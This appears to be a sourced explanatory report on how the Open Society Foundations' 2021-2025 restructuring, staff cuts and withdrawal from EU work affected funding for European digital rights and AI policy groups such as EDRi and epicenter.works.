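# The Restructuring of the Open Society Foundations in the 2020s and Its Effect on Technology Funding

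## What the Open Society Foundations funded in technology before 2021

The Open Society Foundations (OSF) are a network of grantmaking bodies that the financier George Soros founded to support human rights, justice and democratic government. Between 2021 and 2025, OSF reorganised itself twice and cut most of its staff. Before then, it was a major funder of digital rights groups, which defend human rights such as privacy and free expression where digital technology affects them, and of European organisations working on artificial intelligence regulation. How much those groups stood to lose depends on what OSF had been giving them and on what terms.

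Soros left Hungary for London in 1947 and studied under the philosopher Karl Popper, whose "open society" is one in which the state protects individual freedom. He made his fortune with a hedge fund in the United States, and in the 1980s, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he began funding scholars and dissidents in communist Eastern Europe. For years he covered the foundations' costs largely as they arose. In 2017, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Major “Transformation” Underway at OSF*, OSF disclosed that he had raised its endowment to $18 billion, making it the second-largest philanthropic fund based in the United States, after the Gates Foundation.

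Just before the restructuring, OSF had 1,680 staff and worked in more than 120 countries. Its yearly budget was roughly $1.2 billion. About $800 million of that was for grants, and the rest usually went to operations and reserves, according to *Inside OSF's Radical Restructuring*, a 2021 Inside Philanthropy account that draws on internal documents.

OSF was legally many organisations, each with a board responsible for its own money. A Global Board advised on strategy and budget across the network, and OSF's president coordinated each year's decisions. Open Society Foundations' *2018 Budget Overview* (2018) explains that the Global Board did not approve individual grants. Binaifer Nowrojee, then a vice president, described the Global Board's members to Inside Philanthropy as a "set of people who are friends of George Soros". OSF also had eight regional boards and 17 boards for particular issues.

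### How a grant was made

Most of the money passed through permanent programmes, each with its own subject or region, staff and yearly budget. Inside Philanthropy counted seven regional programmes and ten thematic ones. Mark Malloch-Brown, who became president in 2021, said there were 40 separate programmes and foundations.

A programme could spend its budget in two ways. What OSF called a "concept" was the staff's own plan to change something, such as a government policy, which they usually carried out with partners. In "support to the field", staff chose organisations they trusted and let them pursue their own ideas. Concepts tended to be small. In 2018, 198 of them shared $98.5 million, or about half a million dollars each, not counting staff time.

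Programme officers mattered most to applicants because they had what OSF staff called delegated authority, meaning substantial control over the funds in their own portfolios. An officer who knew a field could therefore fund a small organisation in it without first persuading the foundation's leadership. Open Society Foundation London's *Section 172 Report* (2020), a statutory filing by OSF's British arm, likewise describes programme staff as mostly guiding grantmaking, within their programme's strategy and budget.

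As a result, OSF made many small grants. Its median grant was $86,000, against roughly $200,000 at the Ford Foundation and $700,000 at the Gates Foundation, according to an internal evaluation that the consultancy Bridgespan helped conduct. About 71% of OSF's grants were under $250,000, compared with about half of Ford's.

Pedro Abramovay, OSF's director for Latin America, told Inside Philanthropy that giving officers more authority had brought decisions closer to the ground but had also fragmented the institution. For example, he said, an officer responsible for reducing homicide had little reason to cooperate on migration. A group whose support depended on one officer's knowledge and judgement also risked losing that support if the officer left, though this is an inference and not something OSF documented.

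### The Information Program

OSF's main team for technology was the Information Program. It is unclear when the program began, but it was active by May 2008, when it supported a study of exceptions to international copyright law. The Open Society Institute, as OSF's main body was then called, said on its website that the program aimed for the fair distribution of "knowledge and communications resources". In practice, that meant wider access to information. The institute's other projects at the time included free online access to scientific research and a camp in India where activists learned digital campaigning.

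OSF's technology work already included protecting people from harmful uses of technology. One OSF call for proposals, reposted in fundsforNGOs' *Open Information Policy*, offered money to watchdog groups that responded to the repressive use of new communications technologies. Another OSF call on the same site described support for groups documenting Western companies' sales of surveillance technology to repressive governments, and for a campaign to put those sales under export control. It excluded advocacy on US domestic policy. Both notices come from a listing site, so they are better evidence of what OSF wanted to fund than of what it paid for.

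Grossman (2016), in the programme's own bulletin, *News digest*, listed four current or former grantees among the organisations in that issue: European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of European campaign groups; the Electronic Frontier Foundation in San Francisco; Privacy International in London; and IFLA, the international federation of library associations.

By 2018 the programme had turned to online platforms. After the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election, it planned to build a new field of groups that would document and expose the manipulation of public debate online and press the platforms to take responsibility for their part in it. OSF budgeted $2.0 million for this in 2018, enough to place it among the 20 largest of the 198 concepts.

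The programme's whole budget is harder to determine, because OSF published figures by theme and not by team. Under "Information & Digital Rights" it budgeted $11.6 million for grants and other direct costs in 2017 and $13.6 million in 2018, about 2% of the total for such costs in each year. Including administration, the 2018 figure was $16.3 million. The only figure for 2019 is a combined share for journalism and information, which made up 5% of a $1.08 billion budget, according to a fact sheet from the Open Society Foundations (2019). OSF reported spending $27.6 million on information and digital rights in 2020. This is about twice the $13.6 million budgeted for 2018, but the real growth may have been smaller, because one figure is expenditure and the other is a budget.

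Staff numbers are missing. The 2018 budget gives salaries for the network as a whole, not for each programme. OSF merged the team with its journalism programme in 2020, so a separate count would soon have stopped being useful.

### Individual grants, and why there is no total

OSF's tax returns in the United States list recipients one by one. The Open Society Institute's *Form 990-PF* for 2020 includes these grants for work on technology:

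| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Universidad del Rosario, Bogotá | $160,000 | Programme support for its centre on internet and society |
| Article 19, London | $100,000 | Human rights protections in AI systems and internet infrastructure, through technical standards and regulation |
| Campaign for Accountability, Washington | $100,000 | The Tech Transparency Project, which scrutinises large technology companies |
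| InternetLab, São Paulo | $70,000 | The organisation's digital rights strategy, including privacy and free expression, during the pandemic |
| Galli Galli, Nepal | $24,500 | Digitisation and its effect on human rights during the pandemic |

The Article 19 grant clearly funded AI accountability, which is work to hold those who build or use AI systems responsible for the systems' effects. Most of the grant amounts are close to OSF's median.

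Adding up these entries would not produce a total for technology, because the return covers only one legal entity, which is not the largest. The institute disbursed about $281 million for charitable purposes in 2020, while a sister body, the Foundation to Promote Open Society, disbursed about $599 million, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Foundation To Promote Open Society*. The entries above also do not identify the programme behind each grant. Searching by recipient can mislead too, since the return's entry for the Electronic Frontier Foundation is for $162 under a scheme that matches private donations.

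OSF's online grants database is incomplete. Open Society Foundation London acknowledged that OSF left out some grants and altered the descriptions of others, either to comply with data protection law or because disclosure might endanger a grantee or its work.

The larger obstacle to measuring OSF's technology funding is that the work was always spread across several programmes. The Information Program, the journalism programme, the Brussels advocacy office and regional teams for the United States, Europe, Eurasia and Latin America all worked on the manipulation of online debate, for example. Unrestricted grants make the total even harder to calculate. The institute gave the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, a civil rights group in Buenos Aires, $150,000 in general support, and the entry does not divide that sum by subject. The Information & Digital Rights line is the best public measure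 of OSF's technology funding, but these gaps probably make it too low. It may also include spending on libraries and copyright that few people would now call technology policy.

### What digital rights groups do, and why core support matters to them

Technical AI safety research differs from the work in that table. Its practitioners are mostly engineers and scientists who study how to train, test and monitor AI models so that the models behave as their developers intend. Digital rights groups are more concerned with who may use a system, on whom and under what law, and who is liable when it does harm. They comment on draft legislation, investigate, campaign and go to court, typically on subjects such as facial recognition by the police, automated scoring of people who claim social security, and the profiling of job applicants. OSF's reorganisation put this legal and political work on AI governance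 at risk, but affected technical research much less.

Influencing AI policy is slow work. The European Commission published a white paper on AI in 2020 and proposed its AI Act in 2021, and companies lobbied throughout. European AI Fund's *How to Fund Public Interest Work Around AI in Europe?* (2021) argued that policy debates and corporate lobbying often outlast the capacity of civil society groups, which have to divide limited resources among several urgent issues. It called for long-term support over short interventions. In its interviews, campaigners and academics most often prioritized skills in investigation and strategic litigation (court cases chosen for their wider effect), both of which are hard to fit into a one-year project.

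An organisation may spend a core support grant on anything within its mission, including salaries and rent. A project grant pays for a specific piece of work, such as a report or a conference. If a parliament postpones a vote by a year, the project money will be gone when lobbying resumes, but a group of six or seven people with core support can keep the lawyer who has followed the legislation from the start.

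The funder's own expertise also matters, because a generalist may find it difficult to judge whether a small group's plan to influence a technical standard is any good. Open Society Foundation London argued that long relationships with grantees helped its staff decide whether and how to fund them. Groups that OSF turned down had few other funders to approach. Inside Philanthropy noted that OSF supported a kind of advocacy that can struggle to find institutional backing.

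OSF did not always live up to this. More than half of its grants ran for less than a year, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, and some applicants waited one to two years for a reply. None of the five grants in the table is labelled general support, although those to InternetLab and the Bogotá centre came close because they funded an overall strategy. Before 2021, OSF offered small groups informed and fairly flexible funding, often through short grants.

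### The European AI & Society Fund

In 2020 OSF added a second way to fund European groups. A year earlier, several funders had met at the Berlin office of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, to discuss how they might jointly influence the direction of AI in Europe. They settled on a pooled fund, which collects money from several foundations and makes grants on their behalf. It opened in September 2020 as the European AI Fund and later became the European AI & Society Fund. Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund* named seven backers: the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla, the Oak Foundation, OSF and Stiftung Mercator. By August 2021 the Ford Foundation, the Robert Bosch Foundation and Fondation Nicolas Puech had also joined.

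Philea (2020), an association of European foundations, announced the European AI Fund's first call for proposals, worth €1 million. The fund received 220 applications from 28 countries. A committee of its donors invited 32 organisations to submit full proposals, which five outside experts also reviewed. In April 2021 the fund announced 16 grants totalling €1.55 million, having raised the budget because it considered the work urgent. Each grant was between €50,000 and €150,000 and ran for 12 to 18 months, according to the fund's *Annual Report August 2020* (2021).

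King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI* gives the same total and the same number of recipients, but lists only 15 of them, omitting Glitch, which the fund's annual report includes.

Before these grants, in December 2020, the fund had announced support for six organisations, by invitation, to study how European governments were using data and automated systems against Covid-19. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London, for instance, used its grant to examine vaccine passports.

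The fund described the 16 larger grants as "targeted core funding". The money was for building an organisation's capacity in policy and advocacy, so it was more restricted than true core support but less restricted than a project grant. Some recipients specialised in technology, including EDRi, Access Now Europe, AlgorithmWatch and Poland's Panoptykon Foundation. Others worked in other fields, including the European Patients' Forum, the European Network Against Racism and a committee for the rights of sex workers. The fund wanted these groups in the debate because AI was starting to affect the people they represented.

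EDRi had received OSF money by both routes, since it was also a current or former grantee of the Information Program in 2016. OSF's share of EDRi's 2021 grant cannot be determined because the backers pooled their contributions.

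## How the foundations were reorganised between 2021 and 2025

By April 2021, when the European AI Fund announced its 16 grants, OSF had limited its spending and frozen new initiatives. OSF was a few months into what it called a two-year transformation. The work took about four years because a second, deeper reorganisation followed in 2023.

### The 2021 reorganisation

Mark Malloch-Brown, a former deputy secretary-general of the United Nations, became president on 1 January 2021, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Mark Malloch-Brown Tapped as President of Open Society Foundations* (2020). That month Inside Philanthropy reported that OSF's departments would keep full funding for their current staff but only a quarter of the previous year's travel budget.

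In a July memo, Malloch-Brown wrote that OSF could no longer deal effectively with problems such as the pandemic and climate change through "40 separate national, regional and thematic programs and foundations". He proposed six regional programmes instead, for Africa, Asia Pacific, Europe and Eurasia, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and North Africa, and the United States. A single global team would work alongside them on justice, equity and expression. Each theme would have its own director and about $50 million a year. Regional and global staff could also draw on a $100 million reserve.

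The regions were to take over about $75 million of the $87 million in national and regional work that the thematic programmes had been funding. Europe and Eurasia would receive the largest transfer, $25 million. Those figures gave European grantees little reason in 2021 to expect that OSF would decide two years later to withdraw from most of its work in the European Union, although Nowrojee did say that OSF wanted to correct its budget's tilt towards Europe and the United States.

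To reduce staff, OSF offered voluntary buyouts, first to programme staff and then to operations staff, with layoffs to follow if necessary. About 180 programme staff, roughly a fifth to a quarter of those eligible, had accepted by the time Inside Philanthropy published its account. Programme staff who stayed had to live in the region they worked on.

By April 2023 OSF had 1,170 staff, down from 1,684, and had cut its national and regional foundations from 22 to 11, a spokesperson said in Beasley's *Open Society Foundations readies for next phase of reorganization* (2023), published by the development news site Devex. The regional programmes had gained money as planned and controlled more than $527 million, over a quarter more than in 2020, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

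### The 2023 decision

In December 2022 the board elected Alex Soros, George Soros's son, as its chair. It did so quietly, according to The National (2023), and OSF named him as his father's successor the following June. Mersie (2025), in *OSF’s new strategy bets on longer-term, more flexible funding*, described him as the driver of the whole restructuring. That description fits the 2023 changes better than those of 2021, which were well advanced when he became chair. Malloch-Brown also spoke openly in April 2023 about a "next round of change" that the board would discuss in June.

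On 28 June 2023 the board voted unanimously for the opportunity model, which organises most of OSF's grants around time-limited goals instead of permanent programmes. Malloch-Brown explained the decision to grantees in a July letter, *Open Society's New Operating Model*. He expected the new model to require cutting at least 40% of jobs worldwide, or at least 320 of about 800.

The cuts fell unevenly. OSF proposed to remove nearly 80% of roughly 180 posts in Berlin, while about 60 jobs in the United States programme were safe until at least March 2025, according to Beasley's *Morale has hit rock bottom at OSF amid reorganization, staff say* (2023). Employees told the Associated Press that the proposed cut in Brussels was at least 60%. In October OSF told its African staff that Nairobi, Dakar and Johannesburg would stay open, but that it would no longer have anyone in Addis Ababa, Kampala,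 Cape Town, Kinshasa, Abuja or Freetown. Muthoni Wanyeki, who directed the Africa programme, apologised to her staff in an email that Bloomberg obtained and Financial Advisor republished. She wrote that the changes were not what OSF's leaders had "committed to two years ago".

OSF also limited new grants from October 2023 to the end of February 2024, while it moved to the new model. A spokesperson said this would not affect current grantees, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *George Soros’s Open Society Foundations Plans to Limit Grant Making Until February* (2023). The slowdown probably lasted much longer than five months. One employee told Beasley in August 2023 that grants submitted months earlier were "languishing". In March 2024 a spokesperson said only that new grants would "proceed gradually", according to Alexander's *Head of George Soros’ $25 billion charity steps down*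 (2024). In July 2024 the Associated Press wrote that OSF had largely paused new grants for the past year, and in August OSF was still looking forward to "ramping up", according to Igoe's *Global LGBTQ+ orgs lose out in Open Society’s restructuring* (2024). A group whose grant expired in late 2023 could therefore have waited a year or more for OSF to consider a new one, even if its work still suited OSF's priorities.

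### How a grant comes about under the opportunity model

OSF defined opportunities as "bodies of work organized around clear ambitious goals", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *George Soros’s Open Society Foundations Intend to Cut Programs in Europe* (2023). Each opportunity has an end date.

OSF's staff began by researching possible goals. Brian Kagoro, a managing director in Johannesburg, said his team spent more than a year commissioning studies, bringing experts together and consulting opinion polls. The staff then wrote pitches, which the board approved or rejected. The board approved three for Africa, including one lasting five years and another lasting eight, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *George Soros’s Philanthropy Grapples With Limits to Its Power* (2025).

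OSF then builds a team for the goal, led by a director under one of a small group of managing directors. In October 2023 managers told employees that programme jobs would have a "specific timeline/duration", and staff took this to mean nearly everyone would be on a fixed-term contract, according to Beasley's *OSF union says Alex Soros, board won't meet to discuss reorganization* (2023). Because several teams may work in one country, OSF also appointed "geographic leads" to coordinate them.

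Once the goal and the team are in place, OSF looks for grantees. Kagoro's team published calls for proposals, and more than half of the applications came from organisations new to OSF. Another team, which supports people attacked for defending land and water, planned to make mostly three- and five-year grants, its director told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Soros' Open Society Foundations say they remain focused on human rights*). OSF's earlier grants were much shorter. When the term ends, OSF can close the work and move on.

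Nowrojee also wanted to reduce the paperwork. She told Mersie that every grant used to pass through 40 "touch points", however small the risk, and that the average grant took three or four months. OSF created a fast track for renewals and low-risk grants, aiming to complete them in a week or two, but it has not published processing times that would show whether it met that target. Malloch-Brown had earlier said that OSF would do less checking before a grant and pay more attention to its results afterwards.

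Some money stays outside the goals. The Open Society Foundations' *Funding New Paths Toward Open Society* describes multiyear grants to a network of organisations across the world, a rapid reserve fund for crises, and continued support for strategic litigation. The network grants are unrestricted, so they amount to core support.

Before 2021, a small digital rights group needed to convince one programme officer. OSF's "concepts" also had specific goals, but the programmes that ran them could support other work in the same field. Under the opportunity model, the group's subject has to fit a goal the board has already approved, unless OSF chooses the group for a network grant or gives it emergency money. A good group in a field with no approved goal may have no team to apply to. This follows from the model's design, though OSF has not said so itself.

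### From Malloch-Brown to Nowrojee

Binaifer Nowrojee helped run both reorganisations before she became president. She is a Kenyan human rights lawyer who joined OSF in 2004 to lead its East Africa office and later directed its work in Asia from Singapore, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Who Is Binaifer Nowrojee, the New President of Open Society Foundations?*. In 2021, as vice president for organizational transformation, she was in charge of carrying out Malloch-Brown's plan. In 2023 she became joint vice president for programmes with Pedro Abramovay, who had been the Latin America director.

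On 11 March 2024 OSF announced that its board had unanimously chosen Binaifer Nowrojee to succeed Mark Malloch-Brown as president. She took over on 1 June 2024, when he left. Malloch-Brown told staff that he had always meant to be a "bridge" between George Soros's OSF and Alex Soros's. He wrote that the restructuring was largely complete and that it was time to let Alex "put in place his own team". OSF said that Malloch-Brown and the board had decided the timing together.

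Alex Soros thanked Malloch-Brown for steering OSF through a "difficult period" and said that Nowrojee embodied the foundations' spirit, "past and present". George Soros saw her appointment as fulfilling his ambition to make OSF truly global. None of them mentioned a disagreement.

In July 2024 the layoffs were still under way and most of the new programmes needed the board's approval, according to ABC News' *Soros' Open Society Foundations say their restructuring is complete*. Nowrojee told Mersie in April 2025 that OSF had fully "stepped into a new operating model".

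### Staff and offices

The published head counts differ, partly because they refer to different dates and partly because OSF's own representatives have given different starting points.

| Date of the count | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 1,680 | Inside Philanthropy, 2021 |
| Before the cuts | 1,684 | OSF spokesperson in Beasley, April 2023 |
| Before the cuts | 1,700 at the peak | The Chronicle of Philanthropy, September 2025 |
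| Before the cuts | about 2,000 | Nowrojee in Mersie, April 2025 |
| April 2023 | 1,170 | OSF spokesperson in Beasley, April 2023 |
| July 2023 | 800 | The Chronicle of Philanthropy, July 2023 |
| December 2024 | 600 (target) | Nowrojee in ABC News, December 2024 |
| April 2025 | 500 | Nowrojee in Mersie, April 2025 |

The first three figures are effectively the same, but Nowrojee's 2,000 is higher. She may have rounded up, or included people missing from the other counts, such as employees of national foundations that later became independent. OSF lost about 70% of its staff if it started with 1,680, and 75% if it started with 2,000.

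The drop in head count from 1,170 to 800 within three months of 2023 is harder to explain. It came before the 40% cut took effect, so part of it may reflect a change in who counted as OSF staff. A 40% cut from 800 would leave 480, and in October 2023 Bloomberg reported that OSF planned to have fewer than 500 people, but by July 2024 Nowrojee expected 500 to 600. ABC News wrongly gives 800 as the head count for 2021, and Igoe wrongly gives it as the number of people laid off.

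Nowrojee counts about 40 offices at the start and 13 in 2025. The starting figure is sound, since OSF's spokesperson counted 44 offices and Open Society Foundations had once counted 45. But the spokesperson put the number at 12 in April 2023, before OSF announced the African closures. If both counts used the same definition, OSF would have gained an office despite closing several. The April figure probably excluded offices that OSF was already closing or merging, and the spokesperson listed the 11 remaining national foundations separately.

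### The dispute over the reasons

OSF justified the reorganisation mainly as a way to focus its work. Malloch-Brown told Beasley in April 2023 that OSF would have less effect if it spread its money over too many countries. Nowrojee said that separate national teams had suited the spread of democracy in Eastern Europe but made less sense for a pandemic or climate change. OSF also promised larger and longer grants, which its critics had often wanted too. It planned that, from 2023, a quarter of its grants would last at least three years. Aryeh Neier, OSF's first president, defended the staff cuts on different grounds, writing that OSF had once run programmes itself and that giving money to other organisations takes far fewer people.

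Malloch-Brown told grantees that the 2023 changes were "not about belt-tightening", and the budget is mostly consistent with this. It fell by a quarter between 2023 and 2025, from $1.7 billion to $1.27 billion, but remained slightly above the roughly $1.2 billion OSF had before the restructuring. The 2021 budget of $1.5 billion included one-off costs, such as final grants to groups that OSF was leaving. OSF did want to spend less on its own operations, however. "We spend $350 million a year before we even get out of bed," Nowrojee said in 2021, and she later told Mersie that closing programmes and reducing staff had freed money for larger grants.

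Staff had worried since 2021 that the changes would concentrate power at the top. That year, two employees told Inside Philanthropy that OSF was ending programme officers' delegated authority. Leonard Benardo, then executive vice president, replied that the authority was still in place but under review. In 2023 Malloch-Brown denied that OSF was centralising, writing that it was doing "quite the opposite" because the new teams would be spread around the world and work closely with local partners.

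The staff have the stronger argument on this point, because OSF can spread its employees across the world and still have a few people make the important decisions. The Global Board had more than 20 members in 2016 and 2017. By July 2024 it had six, three of them from the Soros family, and it decided which goals OSF would pursue. In 2021 Nowrojee had called the advisory boards a counterbalance to the Global Board's lack of diversity, but by early 2023 OSF had abolished or was about to abolish almost all of them.

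Morale was poor throughout. One employee compared the competition for new posts to musical chairs, with 1,000 people trying to sit on 600 seats. Most of the staff who talked to reporters did so anonymously, and unhappy employees may have been the most likely to talk, but the Communications Workers of America, which represented 145 OSF employees in New York and Washington, made similar complaints openly. In an open letter titled *Open Society Foundation*, the union's District 1 said that staff supported a humane reorganisation but objected to replacing permanent employees with contractors and fixed-term workers. It also asked for better severance and more time for grantees to prepare.

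Lauren Ammons, a union member who worked on OSF's grantmaking operations, said departments that already relied on contractors had become slower at issuing grants because the contractors did not know OSF's systems. If she was right, the new contracts worked against OSF's aim of becoming nimbler. The union asked to meet Alex Soros and the board, and OSF refused. Malloch-Brown directed staff to regular union meetings and the bargaining process, and promised as much information as OSF could give. Nowrojee was more conciliatory when she became president, and acknowledged the "pain and loss" of the previous years.

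The order of events is the hardest thing for OSF to defend. The board settled the minimum size of the staff cut before it chose the goals, although Malloch-Brown promised that "our goals will determine our team structures". Staff asked in August 2023 how OSF could know it no longer wanted their work if it had not yet decided what it did want. In October OSF announced that it had given employees an overview of the work that would move into the new model and the staff it would need. This was a partial answer, but it came more than three months after the board's vote, and OSF did not announce its first major new commitment until July 2024.

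Nowrojee also attributed the African closures to the staff cut, writing that OSF could no longer run many small offices because the board had decided to cut staff by more than 40%. Grantees were left without details of future programmes as old ones closed, though perhaps no large foundation can plan new programmes in detail while keeping all its old ones running. Márta Pardavi, co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that OSF had long funded, said that probably hundreds of groups around Europe had "no idea why this decision came to be".

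## How the cuts reached digital rights and AI groups

Digital rights groups lost their dedicated team at OSF before any known cut to their funding. OSF had begun merging the Information Program with its journalism work by January 2021, according to Inside Philanthropy. Under Malloch-Brown's plan that July, staff who dealt with journalism and online speech would most obviously have fit in the global team's work on expression. But OSF does not appear to have said publicly whether the former Information Program's staff went to that team, joined a regional programme or took the buyout.

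The foundations' technology specialists are even harder to trace after the board's vote in June 2023. The opportunity model had no permanent programmes for a technology team to belong to, and the job cuts that became public were listed by office, not by subject. Some of the specialists may have found posts in the new structure.

OSF offered legal research, communications advice and contacts alongside its money, according to *George Soros foundation’s Europe staffers, grantees in disbelief*, an Associated Press report (Beaty, 2023). Its employees also argued for policies in Brussels themselves. Staff and grantees told Beaty that this made OSF harder to replace than an ordinary funder.

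For technology they were probably right. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who’s funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) drew on interviews with 11 European foundations that had not joined the fund. Several hesitated to support work on AI because they thought their staff or trustees lacked the expertise. One foundation's trustee had taken an interest in AI and paid towards two conferences, but the foundation was unlikely to go further because the subject seemed "too technical". Foundations usually entered the field only when a trustee or programme manager pushed for it, and OSF had once employed a whole team of such people.

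### Tie-off grants

In 2021 OSF reviewed all its global work and recommended $200 million in tie-off grants, final grants that give recipients time to replace a departing funder. Most ran for 12 to 18 months, according to Inside Philanthropy. Laura Silber, OSF's vice president for advocacy and communications, said the grants were largely general support, which recipients could spend as they chose, and gave them "ample time to plan ahead". The staff union disputed that the time was ample, and Gloria Middleton, president of its Local 1180, said her members understood that staff at all levels had asked for a slower exit from fields where OSF had worked for years, and that OSF had refused.

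A group that received an 18-month grant at the end of 2021 would have spent it by mid-2023, just as the board adopted the next round of cuts.

Technology groups probably received little of the $200 million, though the exact amount is unknown. The Global Board had decided to end or greatly reduce global work on public health, education, the care economy, cities, undocumented migrant workers, the future of capitalism and the future of work. It decided the same for everything except litigation at the Open Society Justice Initiative, OSF's legal arm. Digital rights was not on the list. "The future of work" may have included some research on automation, and a patients' or migrants' organisation that studied AI could have lost OSF's support because of its main subject. Regional programmes could continue any of this work from their own budgets.

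### The withdrawal from the European Union

The 2023 decision was a more direct threat. On 20 July Thorsten Klassen, the director of OSF's Berlin office, told his staff by email that the new strategy meant "withdrawal and termination of large parts of our current work" in the EU. OSF proposed deep staff cuts in Berlin and Brussels, and had already told its Barcelona staff in January that their office would close. It planned to finish the layoffs by January 2024, and did not dispute their size when Beaty asked.

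OSF acted on the proposed cuts in Berlin. Its company there spent €8.8 million on severance in 2023, according to Moore TK's audit of the company's accounts, *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2023*. That December, the company's new owner, a foundation in the OSF network, put in another €15 million of capital.

OSF planned to keep some of its work in Europe. A spokesperson told Beaty that it would continue to fund civil society groups across the continent, including those working on the EU's external affairs, and to support Roma communities. At the end of August, Alex Soros replied to critics that OSF was shifting its focus to Eastern Europe, not leaving. He promised to step up work for equal treatment of Europe's 12 million Roma and to stand by the Central European University, which Viktor Orbán had forced out of Budapest, according to Telex's *Alex Soros* (2023).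 These examples offered little reassurance to groups in Brussels or Vienna that lobbied on the EU's own technology laws.

Klassen's email cited the EU's own funding for human rights and pluralism as part of the reason for leaving. This was a weak argument for technology groups. The European AI & Society Fund had reviewed the available public funding that same summer. One EU programme had a €16 million call, but digital rights was only one of its five priorities. The smallest grant was €75,000, and some groups did not apply because the paperwork was too heavy. The EU's main research programme was planning a call on "human-friendly" AI, but the programme usually funds research institutions, and the call did not list civil society among the bodies encouraged to apply.

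The EDRi network listed no grant from the European Commission in 2024. The only EU body among its donors was the European Data Protection Supervisor, which gave €13,900. EDRi may prefer not to take Commission money, since it lobbies the Commission.

### The timing

The board voted two weeks after the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act. Parliament, the member states and the Commission then negotiated the final text until December 2023. OSF was therefore preparing to dismiss most of its Brussels staff during the last months in which campaigners could change the law.

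The EU had already adopted the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, in 2022, and it began to bind the largest platforms in late August 2023. Groups that had spent years on amendments now had to gather evidence of violations and file complaints, which also takes lawyers and several years of funding. OSF employees told Beaty that work on both laws was still under way.

Money probably mattered less than expertise in the final AI Act negotiations. OSF had said its limits on new grants would not affect current grantees, so those groups could keep lobbying. The financial effect would come later, when old grants expired and the new rules needed enforcing.

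### The funding review of June 2023

The best evidence of how much European AI groups relied on OSF is a review that the European AI & Society Fund published in the month of the board's vote. At the time, the fund pooled money from 14 foundations and supported 30 organisations. In February 2023 it asked those organisations who else funded their work. Answering was voluntary, and the fund promised not to show the replies even to its partner foundations, because grantees feared that discussing their funding openly would hurt their chances of getting more. To save grantees work, the fund set no format for the answers, which made the data hard to compare.

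Two-thirds of the grantees also received money directly from at least one of the fund's partner foundations. The fund described a "heavy reliance" on three of them (OSF, the Robert Bosch Foundation and Luminate), especially for core support. It warned that a change of priorities at any of the three would leave the field vulnerable. Several grantees were already worried about strategic discussions at some of the foundations.

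Between them, the groups named 41 other foundations that funded them, and the fund identified 17 more that might help, though few of the 58 explicitly supported work on AI and society. German groups were better served than those in Spain or Poland, which published mostly in their own languages and struggled to become known to foundations. Grantees most wanted multi-year core support. Some said that without it they could offer staff only short contracts.

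Organisations that specialised in technology were the most precarious. Those from fields such as health, migration or the environment could draw on a wider range of donors, but they could still drop AI work after losing a technology funder. Many grantees expected to shrink their AI work considerably, or stop it, if no further funding followed the fund's grant.

The grantees answered four months before the board voted and five months before the Berlin email, so none of this measures harm from OSF's cuts. The fund did not say which foundations' discussions worried the grantees, and it gave no separate figure for OSF. Beaty quoted the review that August in her article about the cuts, where readers could easily mistake its warning about dependence for a finding about the cuts' effects.

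Alberto Alemanno, a law professor at HEC Paris, told Beaty that groups campaigning against abortion or LGBT rights were still marginal in Europe, but that he expected their backers to find "much easier access" if OSF left. He was speaking about European civil society as a whole. For digital rights groups, the more practical question was whether anyone would replace OSF's money, and some of their accounts are detailed enough to show whether anyone did.

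### OSF's share in grantees' accounts

EDRi and epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, both publish how much they receive from each foundation. The EDRi figures below are totals across all the OSF bodies it lists.

| Group and year | Received from OSF | Total income | OSF's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDRi, 2022 | €387,150 | €1,874,099 | 20.7% |
| EDRi, 2024 | €150,150 | €2,148,620 | 7.0% |
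| EDRi, 2025 | €214,813 | €2,467,057 | 8.7% |
| epicenter.works, 2023 | €158,913 | €735,418 | 21.6% |
| epicenter.works, 2024 | €136,406 | €696,135 | 19.6% |
| epicenter.works, 2025 | none listed | €830,752 | 0% |

EDRi's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) lists OSF as the group's largest funder. OSF itself gave €243,739, and the Open Society Initiative for Europe, another part of the network, gave €143,412. By 2024 the Initiative for Europe was no longer a funder and OSF's own contribution had halved. The Justice Initiative had begun to contribute, but the network's total was still €237,000, or 61%, lower than in 2022.

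EDRi nevertheless grew from 15 staff at the end of 2022 to 18 full-time staff two years later. Other foundations gave it about €460,000 more in 2024 than in 2022, based on the 2022 figures and EDRi's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The MacArthur Foundation increased its funding from €12,551 to €226,840, and the Adessium Foundation from €105,300 to €232,500. Together, these two increases exceeded the amount OSF had withdrawn.

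The evidence does not show that these foundations stepped in because OSF left. MacArthur had started its multi-year support in 2022, before the board's vote. The Ford Foundation's timing fits that explanation better. According to the foundation, in November 2023 it approved $1.2 million in general and core support for EDRi, to run from 2024 to the end of 2028, and later raised the amount to $1.5 million. But EDRi recorded less from Ford in 2024 (€169,254) than in 2022 (€204,476), so the grant gave it five years of security without a larger yearly sum to cover the gap. Without OSF's cut, EDRi might have grown faster.

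The choice of starting year also matters. OSF gave the Austrian group €91,055 in 2021 and €256,338 in 2022, according to epicenter.works' *Transparency Report 2021* and *Transparency Report 2022*. OSF's support in 2024 was almost 50% lower than in 2022 but about 50% higher than in 2021. Foundations often pay long grants in uneven instalments, so 2022 may have been an unusually good year for EDRi too. The 2022 figures do suggest that OSF's grants to digital rights groups did not end immediately when the Information Program stopped being a separate team.

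The Austrian group epicenter.works reported about €39,000 less income in its *Transparency Report 2024* than in its *Transparency Report 2023*. OSF's smaller grant accounts for some of this, but donations fell by €52,000, more than twice as much as OSF's contribution did. Total income from grants hardly changed.

*Transparency Report 2025* by epicenter.works, which is meant to include every grant, does not list OSF as a funder. The group's total income still rose by 19%, largely because Global Impact Ventures increased its support from €99,785 to €262,886. That is almost a third of the group's income, so epicenter.works now depends more on Global Impact Ventures than it did on OSF in 2023 or 2024.

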